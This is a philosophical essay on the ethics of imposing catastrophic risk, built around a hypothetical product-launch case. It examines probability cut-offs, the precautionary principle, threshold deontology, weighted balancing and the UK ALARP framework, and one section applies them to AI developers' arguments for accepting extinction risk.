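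The third objection concerns the most severe dangers, which Lundgren and Stefánsson think nobody should ignore. They mention radon, a radioactive gas that building materials usually release in tiny amounts. Smith denies that a low average is enough to make it abnormal for a particular batch to be dangerous, though a clean test of that batch might be enough. He also defends ignoring some extreme possibilities. For example, driving to one shop rather than another might slightly raise the chance of hitting an envoy's car, which might lead to nuclear war. If shoppers had to consider that risk, it could outweigh both distance and price.

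### Catastrophes and precaution

Supporters of the precautionary principle want people to act against serious threats before the science is settled. The 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted at the start of *The precaution controversy*, contains a well-known statement of the principle. Under the declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

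In 2021, Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches put the principle in mathematical form using lexical utilities, which are ordered scores like those in Smith's framework. Harms beyond a certain level of severity affect the higher score, and lesser harms and benefits affect the lower one. An accident that killed 10,000 people would presumably count as a catastrophe, while an investor's $5,000 loss would not. In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, Steel and Bartha (2023) extended the model to choices about dividing resources among several possible catastrophes, or between catastrophes and lesser risks. They argue that even if the model is not quite right in theory, it may work better in practice than one that needs precise probabilities. A firm that knew waiting made a catastrophe less likely could choose to wait without settling whether the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 3,000.

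In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson accepts that the model has practical advantages but argues that it faces a three-way dilemma, with paralysis and cycles of choice among the possible results.

In the launch case, paralysis would mean never launching. The firm could try to avoid this by treating two risks as equal whenever they differ by less than 1 in 10,000, but its preferences could then form a cycle. Suppose the risk falls steadily over the six months and the investors lose the same amount each day. Launching 17 days sooner then adds about 0.9 in 10,000 to the chance of an accident and saves the investors about $45 million. The two risks count as equal, so the firm should prefer the earlier date. Eleven such steps take it from waiting six months to launching now. But launching now is riskier than waiting six months by 9.9 in 10,000,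 so the firm should prefer to wait, and the cycle repeats.

Henry Shue, writing about climate change, proposed setting aside questions of probability, beyond some minimal likelihood, when three criteria are met. The possible losses must be massive. People must understand the mechanism that would cause them, and the conditions for it must be building up. Finally, prevention must be affordable, given the size of the losses and other important demands on people's resources. Under the second criterion, shoppers can ignore the envoy, since nothing suggests that the conditions for that chain of events are building up.

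The losses in the launch case are massive, and the $5,000 that waiting would cost each investor seems affordable. The firm should therefore wait if the engineers understand how the accident would happen and launching now would put the conditions for it in place. Never launching would cost each investor $50,000, which might be too much, so Shue's proposal could let the firm launch after six months even though a strictly lexical rule would forbid it.

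The proposal avoids paralysis by taking cost into account, so it is not strictly lexical. It also gives a well-understood danger with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring the same importance as one with a 1 in 10 chance, if preventing each is affordable. Investors and outsiders are likely to disagree about what is affordable.

### What the cut-off covers and who sets it

A firm that uses a cut-off has to decide what the cut-off applies to. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, the launch case can come out in several ways:

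| The cut-off applies to | Launch now | One delayed launch | Twenty delayed launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each launch | 1 in 1,000: forbidden | 1 in 100,000: permitted | 1 in 100,000 each: permitted |
| All the firm's launches together | 1 in 1,000: forbidden | 1 in 100,000: permitted | 1 in 5,000: forbidden |
| Each of twenty causes | 1 in 20,000: permitted | 1 in 2 million: permitted | 1 in 2 million each: permitted |
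| Each outsider's chance of dying | 1 in 1 million: permitted | 1 in 100 million: permitted | 1 in 5 million: permitted |

Huemer shows that applying the cut-off to each outsider can forbid a small harm while permitting a much larger one, though it may seem fairest because people are harmed one by one. He imagines a soldier in a just war and a rule that nobody may impose more than a 10% risk of death on any innocent person. The soldier can end the war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. No innocent person in those cities has more than a 10% chance of dying, so the rule permits him to destroy the city but not to shoot the man. Under the same kind of rule, the firm could make about 100 immediate launches before any outsider's risk reached 1 in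 10,000. By then, the chance of at least one accident would be nearly 10%, and the expected number of deaths would be 1,000.

Lee-Stronach thinks the right grouping depends on the moral concern behind the rule. If some people bear an unfair share of a danger, such as children who cross the road at weekends, an official should look at their risk in particular. If the danger is spread evenly over the population, as it might be with a nuclear disaster, the official may care only about the chance that it happens. The danger in the launch case is spread evenly, which is a reason to apply the cut-off to the chance of the accident itself.

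The cut-off might also cover several firms. Huemer raises this problem for juries. If jurors must count only their own past verdicts, someone who once convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence may need stronger proof next time. If they must count every jury's verdicts, the standard of proof rises towards certainty. If the cut-off covers each firm separately, twenty firms could each make one delayed launch and together expose the public to a 1 in 5,000 chance of an accident. A single firm could do the same by splitting into twenty companies. If the cut-off covers all firms together, ten launches use it up, and the eleventh is forbidden although it is no more dangerous than the first.

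A regulator could accept that result and treat the cut-off as a budget. It would then have to give up Huemer's principle about two rights, since whether a firm may launch would depend on what other firms had done. That seems a minor loss for a few dozen hazardous launches. It would be much worse for car journeys or criminal trials, because millions of them would soon use up any small budget.

A firm's directors are badly placed to choose the cut-off. If they already know that the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, they can settle on 1 in 500 and call the launch safe. Lee-Stronach's list of relevant factors could help them justify this, since it includes time pressure, which a contractual launch date creates. It would be better if someone with nothing to gain from the launch set the cut-off, and decided what it covers, before the firm estimates the risk.

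Any cut-off above zero lets firms risk some deaths for the sake of returns. With a cut-off of a 1 in 10,000 chance, a launch that could kill 10,000 people can carry almost one expected death and still count as safe. The firm never has to weigh that expected death against investors' returns, because the rule excludes any risk below the cut-off.

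## How much good could license endangering the public

An absolute ban on killing innocent people applies however many lives depend on breaking it. Threshold deontology keeps the ban but allows exceptions when enough is at stake. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, gives two cases that make this view attractive. Leona, a surgeon, could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. Janik could stop nuclear devices from killing everyone between Washington and Boston, but only by removing a detonator from inside an innocent bystander, who would die. Many people think Leona must not kill and Janik may.

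The legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist in 1989. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) explains his view that some acts are wrong even though they do more good than harm, but become permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if they do enough good. This is especially so if the good consists of averting something horrible rather than merely making people well off.

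There is no agreed figure for how much good is enough. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, quotes Thomas Nagel, who gave the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of an evil large enough to justify killing one person to prevent them. Moore would set the threshold for torturing an innocent person so high that an interrogator would hardly ever reach it.

### Fixed amounts and ratios

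The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), proposed adding moral constraints to cost-benefit analysis through threshold functions. Let *b* be the good an act would do and *h* the harm it would cause, both counted in lives. An additive function permits the act only if *b* − *h* > *K*, where *K* is a fixed amount. A multiplicative function permits it only if *b* > *m* × *h*, where *m* is a number greater than 1. A stricter rule combines the two and requires *b* > *K* + *m* × *h*. *K* and *m* can rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that killing someone takes far more justification than punching him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the sliding-scale version.

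Suppose the firm in the launch case has a mission to save lives, and launching now would save 500 people who would otherwise die during the six-month wait. The early launch adds 9.9 expected deaths, so it saves about 50 people for each additional expected death. The table applies a ratio threshold with *m* = 50 and an absolute threshold with *K* = 1,000 to this case and three others.

| | Lives saved | Added expected deaths | Ratio threshold (more than 50 to 1) | Absolute threshold (net gain above 1,000) |
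|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 10 | 0.1 | 100 to 1: permitted | 9.9: forbidden |
| Mission variant | 500 | 9.9 | 50.5 to 1: permitted | 490.1: forbidden |
| Three such launches | 1,500 | 29.7 | 50.5 to 1: permitted | 1,470.3: permitted |
| Very dangerous launch | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 to 1: forbidden | 5,000: permitted |

The absolute threshold forbids one launch but permits three together, so a firm could get permission by combining dangerous launches. It also permits a launch that kills one person for every two it saves, if the numbers are big enough. The ratio threshold avoids both problems, but it treats saving 51 people and killing one the same as saving 51,000 and killing 1,000. The combined rule forbids all four cases in the table, but it would permit 201 launches like the mission variant if the firm could treat them as a single plan.

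### Whether any level is arbitrary

In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Ellis (1992) imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder somebody. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so on her view the murder becomes right somewhere in between. Ellis argues that any point she picks would be arbitrary, and that the difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

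His reason is that the two considerations have no common scale. On his view, murder is wrong in itself, whatever it leads to, while saving lives matters as a goal. He contrasts this case with that of a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a heart-attack patient to hospital. People will disagree about how fast the driver may go, but they know how to argue about it, because the limit and the excuse both concern danger to life. They have no similar way to work out how many hostages must be saved to offset a murder.

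A firm's case may look more like the driver's. If the duty not to endanger people exists to keep deaths down, then lives saved and lives risked can be measured on the same scale, and Ellis's objection is much weaker. But the case for a threshold is also much weaker, since a firm that cared only about keeping deaths down would have no reason to insist on saving 50 lives for each one lost. If the duty instead protects people's authority over their own bodies, as Quinn thought, Ellis's objection applies in full.

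Moore compared the worry to asking how many stones make a heap, since people can recognise heaps without knowing the number. Ellis replies that a vague boundary still has to lie somewhere, and that placing it "roughly between 50 and 60" needs as much justification as placing it at 56. People's agreement about which shades are red and which are orange settles roughly where the boundary between those colours lies. Ellis denies that agreement could settle a moral question, because anyone must be able to ask whether their group's morality is mistaken.

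Cook thinks agreement can settle where the threshold lies. He replaces the single point with a range. If the range runs from Act 50 to Act 100, for example, you must refuse to commit the murder below it, may commit the murder or refuse within it, and must commit the murder above it. He would find the ends of the range by asking people about many cases and averaging their considered judgements within each culture. He does not think this is arbitrary, because the theory is meant to systematise common sense, and people can revise their judgements later.

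This procedure would establish what a community believes about thresholds, but Ellis asked what could justify that belief. Cook quotes Alexander as wanting a deeper explanation even if almost everyone's intuitions favoured a threshold of 56. Averaging also raises a practical difficulty for companies. If an accident could affect two countries with different averages, risking it might be permissible in one and forbidden in the other.

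Ellis proposes treating such moral requirements like laws. A legislature that wanted an exception to the law against murder would use the law's aim to find a sensible range, then pick a point within it arbitrarily. A safety regulator could likewise fix the ratio at 50 without claiming that 49 is morally different, and firms would at least know the rule in advance. But this proposal gives up the idea that some acts are wrong in themselves, which attracted many people to deontology.

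### Moving people across the line

In cases that Cook quotes at length, Alexander supposes that the police may torture an innocent person only to save at least 100 lives. In one, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages beside bombs. The police torture his innocent mother on live television until he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 people are now in danger, so the police apparently have to stop. The torture has saved one person, and the other 99 counted only towards the threshold that permitted it.

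Cook replies that the torture is one continuing process, justified from start to finish by the 100 lives it will save, so the police should carry on. He adds that if the terrorist stopped talking after giving up fifty hostages, the torture would never have been permissible. The verdict then depends on something the police could not know when they began. In the mission variant, a launch that saved 480 people when the firm had good reason to expect 500 would have been wrong from the start. Directors need a rule based on the number of people they can reasonably expect to save, and they need to apply it again if they learn more, because the patients a product has already saved are no reason to keep endangering people with it.

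In another of Alexander's cases there are only 99 hostages. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving near the bomb, which brings the number to 100, and then torture the mother and save everyone. The man was already at some risk of injury from the blast, so the trick may have left him safer. Cook thinks it was still wrong, because the police wronged one person as a means to harming another, and 100 lives are barely enough to justify one such act, though a million might justify both.

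A firm could try something similar. With a ratio of 50, the early launch has to save more than 495 people. If it would save only 490, the firm could withdraw an older treatment so that ten more patients depended on the new one. Cook's reply explains what is wrong with that, but it does not cover the case where ten more patients fall ill and the launch becomes permissible through nobody's fault. Any rule with a cut-off has this feature. Cook's range makes it less troubling because a firm just past the lower end may launch but does not have to.

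### Whether the view still protects anyone

In *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?* (2003), Saul Smilansky argues that threshold deontologists are wrong to call their theory deontological. If terrorists will destroy a city unless the authorities punish an innocent man, he thinks it may be right to punish the man, but not on deontological grounds. Someone who accepts the punishment is a pluralist, who cares about both constraints and consequences and sometimes lets one override the other. Alexander objects more sharply that threshold deontologists treat people as resources for others once the number of people at stake reaches the threshold.

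Borrowing an image from Joseph Raz, Moore compares good consequences in threshold deontology to water rising behind a dam. The water has no effect until it reaches the top, and good consequences below the threshold do nothing to license the act. Cook accepts that a theory with low thresholds would deserve Smilansky's label. With a ratio like 50 to 1, though, threshold deontologists and absolutists agree about almost every real decision. Cook also thinks that breaking a constraint remains wrong in one respect even when it is right overall, so the person who breaks it may have to make amends.

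The multiplicative function fits this defence poorly, because a consequentialist who counted each death she caused as fifty deaths would reach the same verdicts without needing to mention constraints. An additive function or a range is harder to restate in consequentialist terms.

Johnson tries to show that the constraint still applies beyond the threshold. She compares Claudia, who saves 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to charity, with a version of Janik's case in which he kills one person to save 10,001. Each saves a net 10,000 people. Claudia can simply be delighted, but if Janik were delighted, anyone would worry about his character. He should feel what Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, which combines guilt and anguish with the knowledge that he did what he had to do. Unlike de Wijze, Johnson denies that the act was wrong. She thinks the remorse is fitting because Janik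 has compromised someone's dignity.

Johnson also derives the threshold from respect for persons, which also supports the prohibition. Respect requires Janik to take account of everyone his choice affects, and she argues that he isn't really doing so if no number of them could change his decision. An absolutist could answer that Janik considered the 10,001 people seriously and found that they had no claim to be saved by murder. Johnson's argument also doesn't settle how high the threshold should be, and she doubts that any foundational theory will.

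The directors' remorse would be worth little to outsiders facing a dangerous launch unless it led to something they could use, such as medical care and compensation for families after an accident.

### Whether returns can ever be enough

The benefits weighed so far have been lives saved, but if any good counts, investors' money does too. At $10 million a life, the 9.9 added expected deaths come to $99 million, so if the benefit must be 50 times the harm, it must reach $4.95 billion. Investors in the launch case lose $500 million by waiting, so the firm has to wait, though it could launch if they stood to lose $5 billion. Such a rule gives the largest companies the most freedom to endanger the public, because they have the most money at stake.

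Samantha Brennan, in work that Cook discusses, proposes two limits on when benefits to others can justify harming someone. First, a beneficiary's interest counts only if he or she has at least some minimum at stake, so preventing minor headaches could not help to justify a murder, however many people were spared. Second, at least one beneficiary must have as much at stake as the victim. If a loss of $5,000 falls below the minimum, investors' losses add nothing to the justification, whether there are 100,000 investors or 100 million. If the minimum is lower, the second limit still prevents losses of that size from justifying a death on their own.

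Cook objects to both limits. He argues that preventing a million headaches must be some reason to act, even if it could not justify a murder by itself. Against the second limit, his example is a million people who will each lose a thumb unless you remove one person's arm. Brennan's rule forbids removing the arm, but if one more person is about to lose an arm, all million thumbs can count.

The dispute matters when a product both saves lives and makes money. Suppose the early launch would save 490 people, five fewer than the required 495, and would also save investors $500 million. On Cook's view the money counts, and at $10 million a life it would be worth another 50 lives, enough to permit the launch. On Brennan's view the money cannot make up the shortfall if $5,000 is below the minimum. Her view seems closer to what most people would accept, since it is hard to imagine telling a victim's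 family that saving the patients did not justify the risk until the money for investors was added.

If money is excluded altogether, so that only saving lives can license a danger to life, the firm is never permitted to launch, just as under strict lexical priority, unless the rule exempts very small risks. Even the delayed launch in the original case carries 0.1 expected deaths and saves nobody. The phrase "as much at stake as the victim" is also ambiguous. Before the launch, each outsider faces only a one-in-a-million risk of death, which most investors would accept to avoid losing $5,000. Brennan's second limit therefore excludes the investors only if "the victim" means someone who actually dies.

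### Lives that depend on the returns

Some investors may need the money to stay alive. Johnson discusses a parallel case in which breaking someone's little finger would save a species of tree. On her view, saving the species is not enough to justify this, because trees have no dignity. But losing the species would harm many people, and preventing that harm might be enough. Money could count in the same indirect way, because some people would suffer without it.

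An early launch is unlikely to save many more lives than it takes. If 10 of the 100,000 investors would die for lack of $5,000, the launch would save about one person for each expected death, as in Ellis's Act 1. For it to save 50 people for each expected death, about one investor in 200 would have to die from the loss. A firm that knew its investors were so vulnerable could help those few with a hardship fund, which would cost far less than $500 million.

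A charitable investor poses a harder case. Suppose a foundation would receive the whole $500 million and could save a life for every $5,000 it spends. The early launch would then save 100,000 people, over 10,000 for each expected death, which passes any threshold mentioned so far except perhaps Moore's. Almost any dangerous but lucrative project would pass if its owners gave the proceeds away. Nagel's formulation suggests an answer, since it allows killing only if this is "the only way" to prevent the greater evil. The foundation could save the same people with money from elsewhere, and other donors could help. If they could not, a threshold deontologist would have to explain why these people count for less than patients who need the product itself.

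### When the danger reaches everyone

In Alexander's third case, the police are permitted to torture one person to save 100, but they torture two, the terrorist's brother and sister. He asks whether they have wronged both or only one, and if only one, which. A launch that endangers more people than its benefits can justify raises a similar question. It is more natural to say that every outsider has a complaint than to single out some of them as the surplus.

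The case also shows that the required good grows with the number of victims. At a threshold of 50 lives saved for each life lost, knowingly killing 10,000 people would require saving 500,000. The mission variant saves 500, and passes only because the firm multiplies the requirement by the added chance of an accident, 0.00099, which lowers it to 495. Reducing the threshold in proportion to the probability lets a firm take a small chance of doing something it could never justify doing for certain, but not reducing it at all would be as paralysing as a lexical rule that counts every risk. Threshold deontologists need a principle between these two, and their standard examples do not provide one, because in them somebody certainly dies.

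Perhaps *m* should also rise with the size of the disaster, because an accident that destroys a whole town kills the people who would have rebuilt it and looked after the survivors. If a risk of that kind required 500 lives saved for each expected death, the early launch would have to save 4,950 people.

If an accident could kill everyone, a technology cannot save more living people than it puts at risk. Suppose it would save every living person from death if it worked and kill them all if it failed. If the required ratio of expected lives saved to expected lives lost is 50, the chance of failure could be no more than 1 in 51, or about 2%. The limit would be much lower if it also counted the future generations who would never exist after an extinction.

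### The mission argument

Some AI developers accept that their technology could kill everyone but build it anyway, arguing that the good it could do, or the harm it could prevent, justifies the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends a similar view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considering only people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. On those figures, going ahead increases expected years of life as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%.

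A threshold deontologist would not accept 97%. The limit falls to about 40% if each year of life taken from someone counts 50 times as much as a year gained, and to about 2%, as above, if we count lives instead of years. Which limit applies depends on whether an extra thousand years of life is a rescue or a benefit, and Moore's contrast between averting horrors and making people well off gives some reason to count those years for less. The comparison with surgery also assumes that the patient chooses the operation, but nobody has asked most of the people who would bear this risk.

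The 97% limit applies to a choice between superintelligence now and never. Firms usually decide between now and later, and in Bostrom's fuller models, which allow for progress in safety, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Even if superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. With a ratio of 50, a reduction of about 1 in 7,000 would be enough to require the delay.

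Anthropic makes a different argument, in which the benefit is a reduction in the danger itself. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in 2026, the company calls its strategy "a calculated bet". It holds that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Suppose a rival's launch would carry a 1 in 500 chance of the accident in the launch case, or 20 expected deaths, and the careful firm's launch would carry 10. If the careful firm displaces its rival, expected deaths fall from 20 to 10. If both launch, they rise to 30. So the careful firm makes the public safer on average only if it has a better than even chance of displacing the rival and does not make the rival hurry.

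Even if the firm were certain to displace a more dangerous one, it would prevent 20 expected deaths while causing 10, which falls far short of a required ratio of 50. Under threshold deontology, killing one person to stop someone else from killing two is clearly wrong. That verdict is less convincing here, because a firm that reliably replaced a worse danger would reduce the risk to every outsider, and none of them would have reason to object beforehand. The bet is therefore much easier to defend if displacement is likely than if the firm only hopes to set a good example. However, any developer that believes it is the most careful can make the same argument, and they cannot all be right.

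In each version the developer also estimates the benefits that are supposed to justify its own conduct. The mission variant exceeds its threshold by five lives in 500, so a firm that overestimated the benefit by 2% would get the wrong answer. Competition makes such errors more dangerous. When any one of several parties can act alone, the one that acts tends to have overestimated the benefit most, a problem Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse (2016). If five firms estimate the lives saved at 300, 350, 400, 450 and 500, only the last will launch, though the true number is probably nearer 400. An outside body that checked the estimate of benefits as strictly as the estimate of risk would remove some of this bias.

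A firm also has to show that it cannot get the benefit more safely. Suppose that in the mission variant, the first month of safety work cuts the chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Waiting that month would lose about 83 lives and avoid 9 expected deaths from an accident, so skipping it saves only about 9 people for each expected death it adds, far below the threshold of 50. Skipping the other five months saves about 417 people and adds 0.9 expected deaths, or more than 460 people saved for each. The firm must therefore wait one month and may then launch, although the average over all six months seemed to permit an immediate launch.

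## Weighted balancing of safety against investors' losses

Under a balancing rule, the firm compares the danger to the public with its investors' losses, however small, and gives one of the two extra weight. The rule contains no ban that a large enough benefit would have to override.

### Ross on the weight of duties

Ross held, as Foot later did, that the duty not to injure people is usually more binding than the duty to benefit them. He was less definite about promises. He thought they had great force, but he would break a trivial one to prevent a serious accident or help its victims. If the duty to help the victims can outweigh a promise, the duty not to cause the accident presumably can too.

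Ross also thought that a promise has weight beyond the good that keeping it does. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, he thought you should keep it, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. By this reasoning, a contract with investors has weight beyond the money they stand to lose, so both public safety and the investors' claims may deserve extra weight.

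He denied that any general rule could set the weight of each duty. Quoting Aristotle, he wrote that the decision rests with perception. Even after careful thought, a person has only a probable opinion about what is right and takes a moral risk by acting on it. Conscientious directors may decide this way, but outsiders cannot check a director's perception, and directors who own shares may perceive what suits them. Other writers have therefore tried to state the weights explicitly.

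### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy devised a formula to describe how constitutional courts decide between conflicting principles, such as free speech and privacy:

Wᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

In the launch case, let *i* stand for public safety and *j* for the investors' claims. Iᵢ measures how seriously launching now would set back public safety, and Iⱼ measures how seriously waiting would set back the investors. Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the abstract weights of the two principles, or their importance apart from this case. Rᵢ and Rⱼ measure how reliable the evidence for each setback is. Safety prevails if the result, Wᵢⱼ, is above 1, and the investors' claims prevail if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, and Alexy leaves the decision-maker free to choose.

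Alexy usually scores setbacks and abstract weights as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). He scores reliability as 1 for certain evidence, ½ for plausible evidence and ¼ for claims that are merely not evidently false. One of his examples is a German ruling on health warnings for tobacco. The warnings interfere only lightly with the producers' freedom to trade, while smoking seriously endangers health. If everything else is equal, the result is 4/1 in favour of the warnings.

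Suppose life has an abstract weight of 4 and money a weight of 2, and losing $5,000 is a light setback that is certain to happen. The investors' side then scores 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. The score for safety depends on where the accident's probability enters the formula.

| How the firm scores the danger | Safety's score | Wᵢⱼ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death is a serious setback, with the lowest reliability | 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4 | 2 | Wait |
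| Death is a serious setback, with the added probability as its reliability | 4 × 4 × 0.00099 = 0.016 | 0.008 | Launch |
| A one-in-a-million risk is a light setback, and certain | 1 × 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 | Wait |

The last version fits Alexy's definitions best, because reliability concerns the quality of the evidence, and good evidence can support a low probability. But its verdict depends entirely on the abstract weights, and if life and money had equal weights, the result would be a stalemate. The formula also has no term for the number of people affected, so the result would be the same whether the accident threatened 10 people or 10 million. A firm deciding about a large accident therefore needs something else.

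### A multiplier on expected harm

A simpler method is to put a money value on expected deaths, multiply it by some number *m*, and choose the option with the lowest total cost. At $10 million a life, launching now costs $100 million × *m*. Waiting six months costs $500 million plus $1 million × *m*, because some danger remains. The table also includes never launching, which costs investors $5 billion.

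| Multiplier | Launch now | Wait six months | Never launch | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $501 million | $5 billion | Launch now |
| 2 | $200 million | $502 million | $5 billion | Launch now |
| 10 | $1 billion | $510 million | $5 billion | Wait |
| 5,000 | $500 billion | $5.5 billion | $5 billion | Never launch |

If safety gets no extra weight, launching now is the best option by a wide margin. Waiting becomes the best option once *m* exceeds about 5.05, which is $500 million divided by the $99 million value of avoiding 9.9 deaths, and remains so until *m* reaches 4,500. People who disagree widely about the multiplier can therefore agree about what to do. The rule also avoids the problem that cut-offs have with repeated risks. If one delayed launch is worth its danger, so are twenty independent ones, because the costs and benefits both grow twentyfold.

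Choosing the multiplier is a moral judgment. Engineers can estimate the chance of the accident and accountants can estimate the cost of delay, but neither can show whether *m* should be 2 or 10. A firm that uses 1 is claiming that exposing strangers to death for profit needs no more justification than any other cost of the same size, while using 10 implies that it needs ten times as much. A firm can also make this judgment when it sets the value of a life, since raising that value from $10 million to $51 million would reverse the verdict without any multiplier.

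Ford gave safety no extra weight in a 1973 analysis of fuel leaks in cars that roll over. The company estimated that fitting a safety device to 12.5 million cars and light trucks would cost $137 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires. It valued preventing them at $49.5 million, using a government figure of about $200,000 a life. The cost was about 2.8 times the benefit, so multiplying the benefit by 3 would have favoured the device.

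If the investors' contract deserves extra weight, as Ross's example suggests, only the ratio between that weight and the safety multiplier *m* matters. If a broken promise makes the investors' loss count double, the loss counts as $1 billion, and the firm should wait only if *m* exceeds 10.1. A firm could offset almost any multiplier by giving its promises enough weight, which is a reason to accept Lin's view that a promise cannot help to justify an otherwise wrongful act.

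### Gross disproportion in British law

British courts adopted a weighted balance in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether it had been "reasonably practicable" to make the road secure. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may omit the precaution only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and so must take it even if the two are roughly equal.

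The test now extends well beyond mines. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors usually call this reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces most of this law, describes gross disproportion as a bias towards safety. It thinks the bias should grow with the risk, because another judge in *Edwards* said that cost deserves less weight as risk increases.

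Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a firm may rule out a safety measure if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than a "disproportion factor". In the checklist's example, a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life would be worth about £9,300 in prevented casualties. The factor is unlikely to be more than 10, so the firm might have to spend up to about £93,000. It would have to justify using a smaller factor.

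For nuclear risks, HSE cites factors from its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE calls these rules of thumb and has no formula for choosing a factor, which depends on the circumstances.

In the launch case, waiting costs 5.05 times its benefit, so the firm would have to wait under a factor of 10 but not under a factor of 2. Each outsider's risk is low, which favours 2. But HSE also thinks the judgement should reflect the danger of many deaths at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills 10 people than to 10 accidents that kill one each. An accident that could kill 10,000 is therefore a good candidate for the higher factor.

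Even with a disproportion factor of 2, the firm might not be entitled to launch. According to the HSE checklist, some inputs to these calculations may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the firm has already used a suitably cautious estimate, a ratio less than 3 times the disproportion factor is not compelling evidence against a precaution. The firm's ratio is only about 2.5 times the disproportion factor.

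The law also restricts what counts as a cost. HSE does not accept a firm's inability to afford a measure, or the financial viability of its project, as a reason for less safety, so a struggling firm must meet the same standard as a rich competitor. Under the HSE checklist, the cost of a delay that merely postpones production includes the interest on the postponed income and certain running costs, but not the income itself. If the $500 million in the launch case were income delayed by six months rather than lost, the interest at 10% a year would be $25 million, and waiting would be worthwhile without any multiplier.

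### A limit above the balance and a cut-off below it

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major accidents could happen, divides risks into three regions, and costs are weighed against benefits only in the middle one. A firm must reduce intolerable risks almost whatever the cost. It may run tolerable risks, the middle region, if it has reduced them as low as reasonably practicable. Broadly acceptable risks are low enough that inspectors do not usually ask firms to reduce them further.

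HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives numerical guidelines. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for either group. An accident that could kill 50 or more people is intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. HSE still presents this document as its decision-making process. We can apply the guidelines to the launch case by assuming that all the danger falls within one year.

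| Test | Launch now | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each outsider's risk: 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million: passes | 1 in 100 million: passes |
| Limit on accidents that kill 50 or more: 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000: fails | 1 in 100,000: passes |
| Broadly acceptable risk to each outsider: 1 in 1 million | On the boundary | Well below |
| Cost of the next safer option, divided by its benefit | 5.05: depends on the factor | 4,500: grossly disproportionate |

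The immediate launch fails because of the number of people it could kill at once, although the danger to each of them is almost negligible. Because this risk is intolerable, HSE does not let a cost-benefit analysis justify it. The delayed launch passes, but the guideline sets the same limit for an accident that kills 50 people as for one that kills 10,000. Safety engineers often extend the guideline by lowering the permitted chance in proportion to the number of deaths. The limit for 10,000 deaths would then be 1 in a million, and even the delayed launch would exceed it tenfold.

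HSE's approach combines rules that philosophers usually discuss separately. The upper limit works much like lexical priority, the disproportion factor is a weighted balance, and the broadly acceptable region resembles a de minimis cut-off. This cut-off is less strict than most, because the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions continues below it. A firm therefore still has to fit a safety device that costs a dollar, which a strict cut-off would let it omit.

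The limit on individual risk also protects people from concentrated danger, which a balance would not take into account. Suppose the danger in the launch case fell entirely on 10,000 people living beside the factory, giving each a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Expected deaths would still be 10, so the balance would not change, but each neighbour's risk would be ten times the limit.

In most workplaces nobody does these calculations. Inspectors compare what a firm does with established good practice, and HSE does not let firms use cost-benefit analysis to undermine that practice. A firm with a new technology may have no established practice to follow, so its choice of weights matters more.

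### Whether lives and money have a common scale

In a 1988 case, the American judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing unlike interests to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Joseph Raz's work on incommensurable values makes this objection more precise. Suppose the board cannot say whether preventing 9.9 expected deaths is better or worse than saving $500 million. If the two were equally good, saving one more dollar would be better than preventing the deaths. It plainly would not be, so the two options are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

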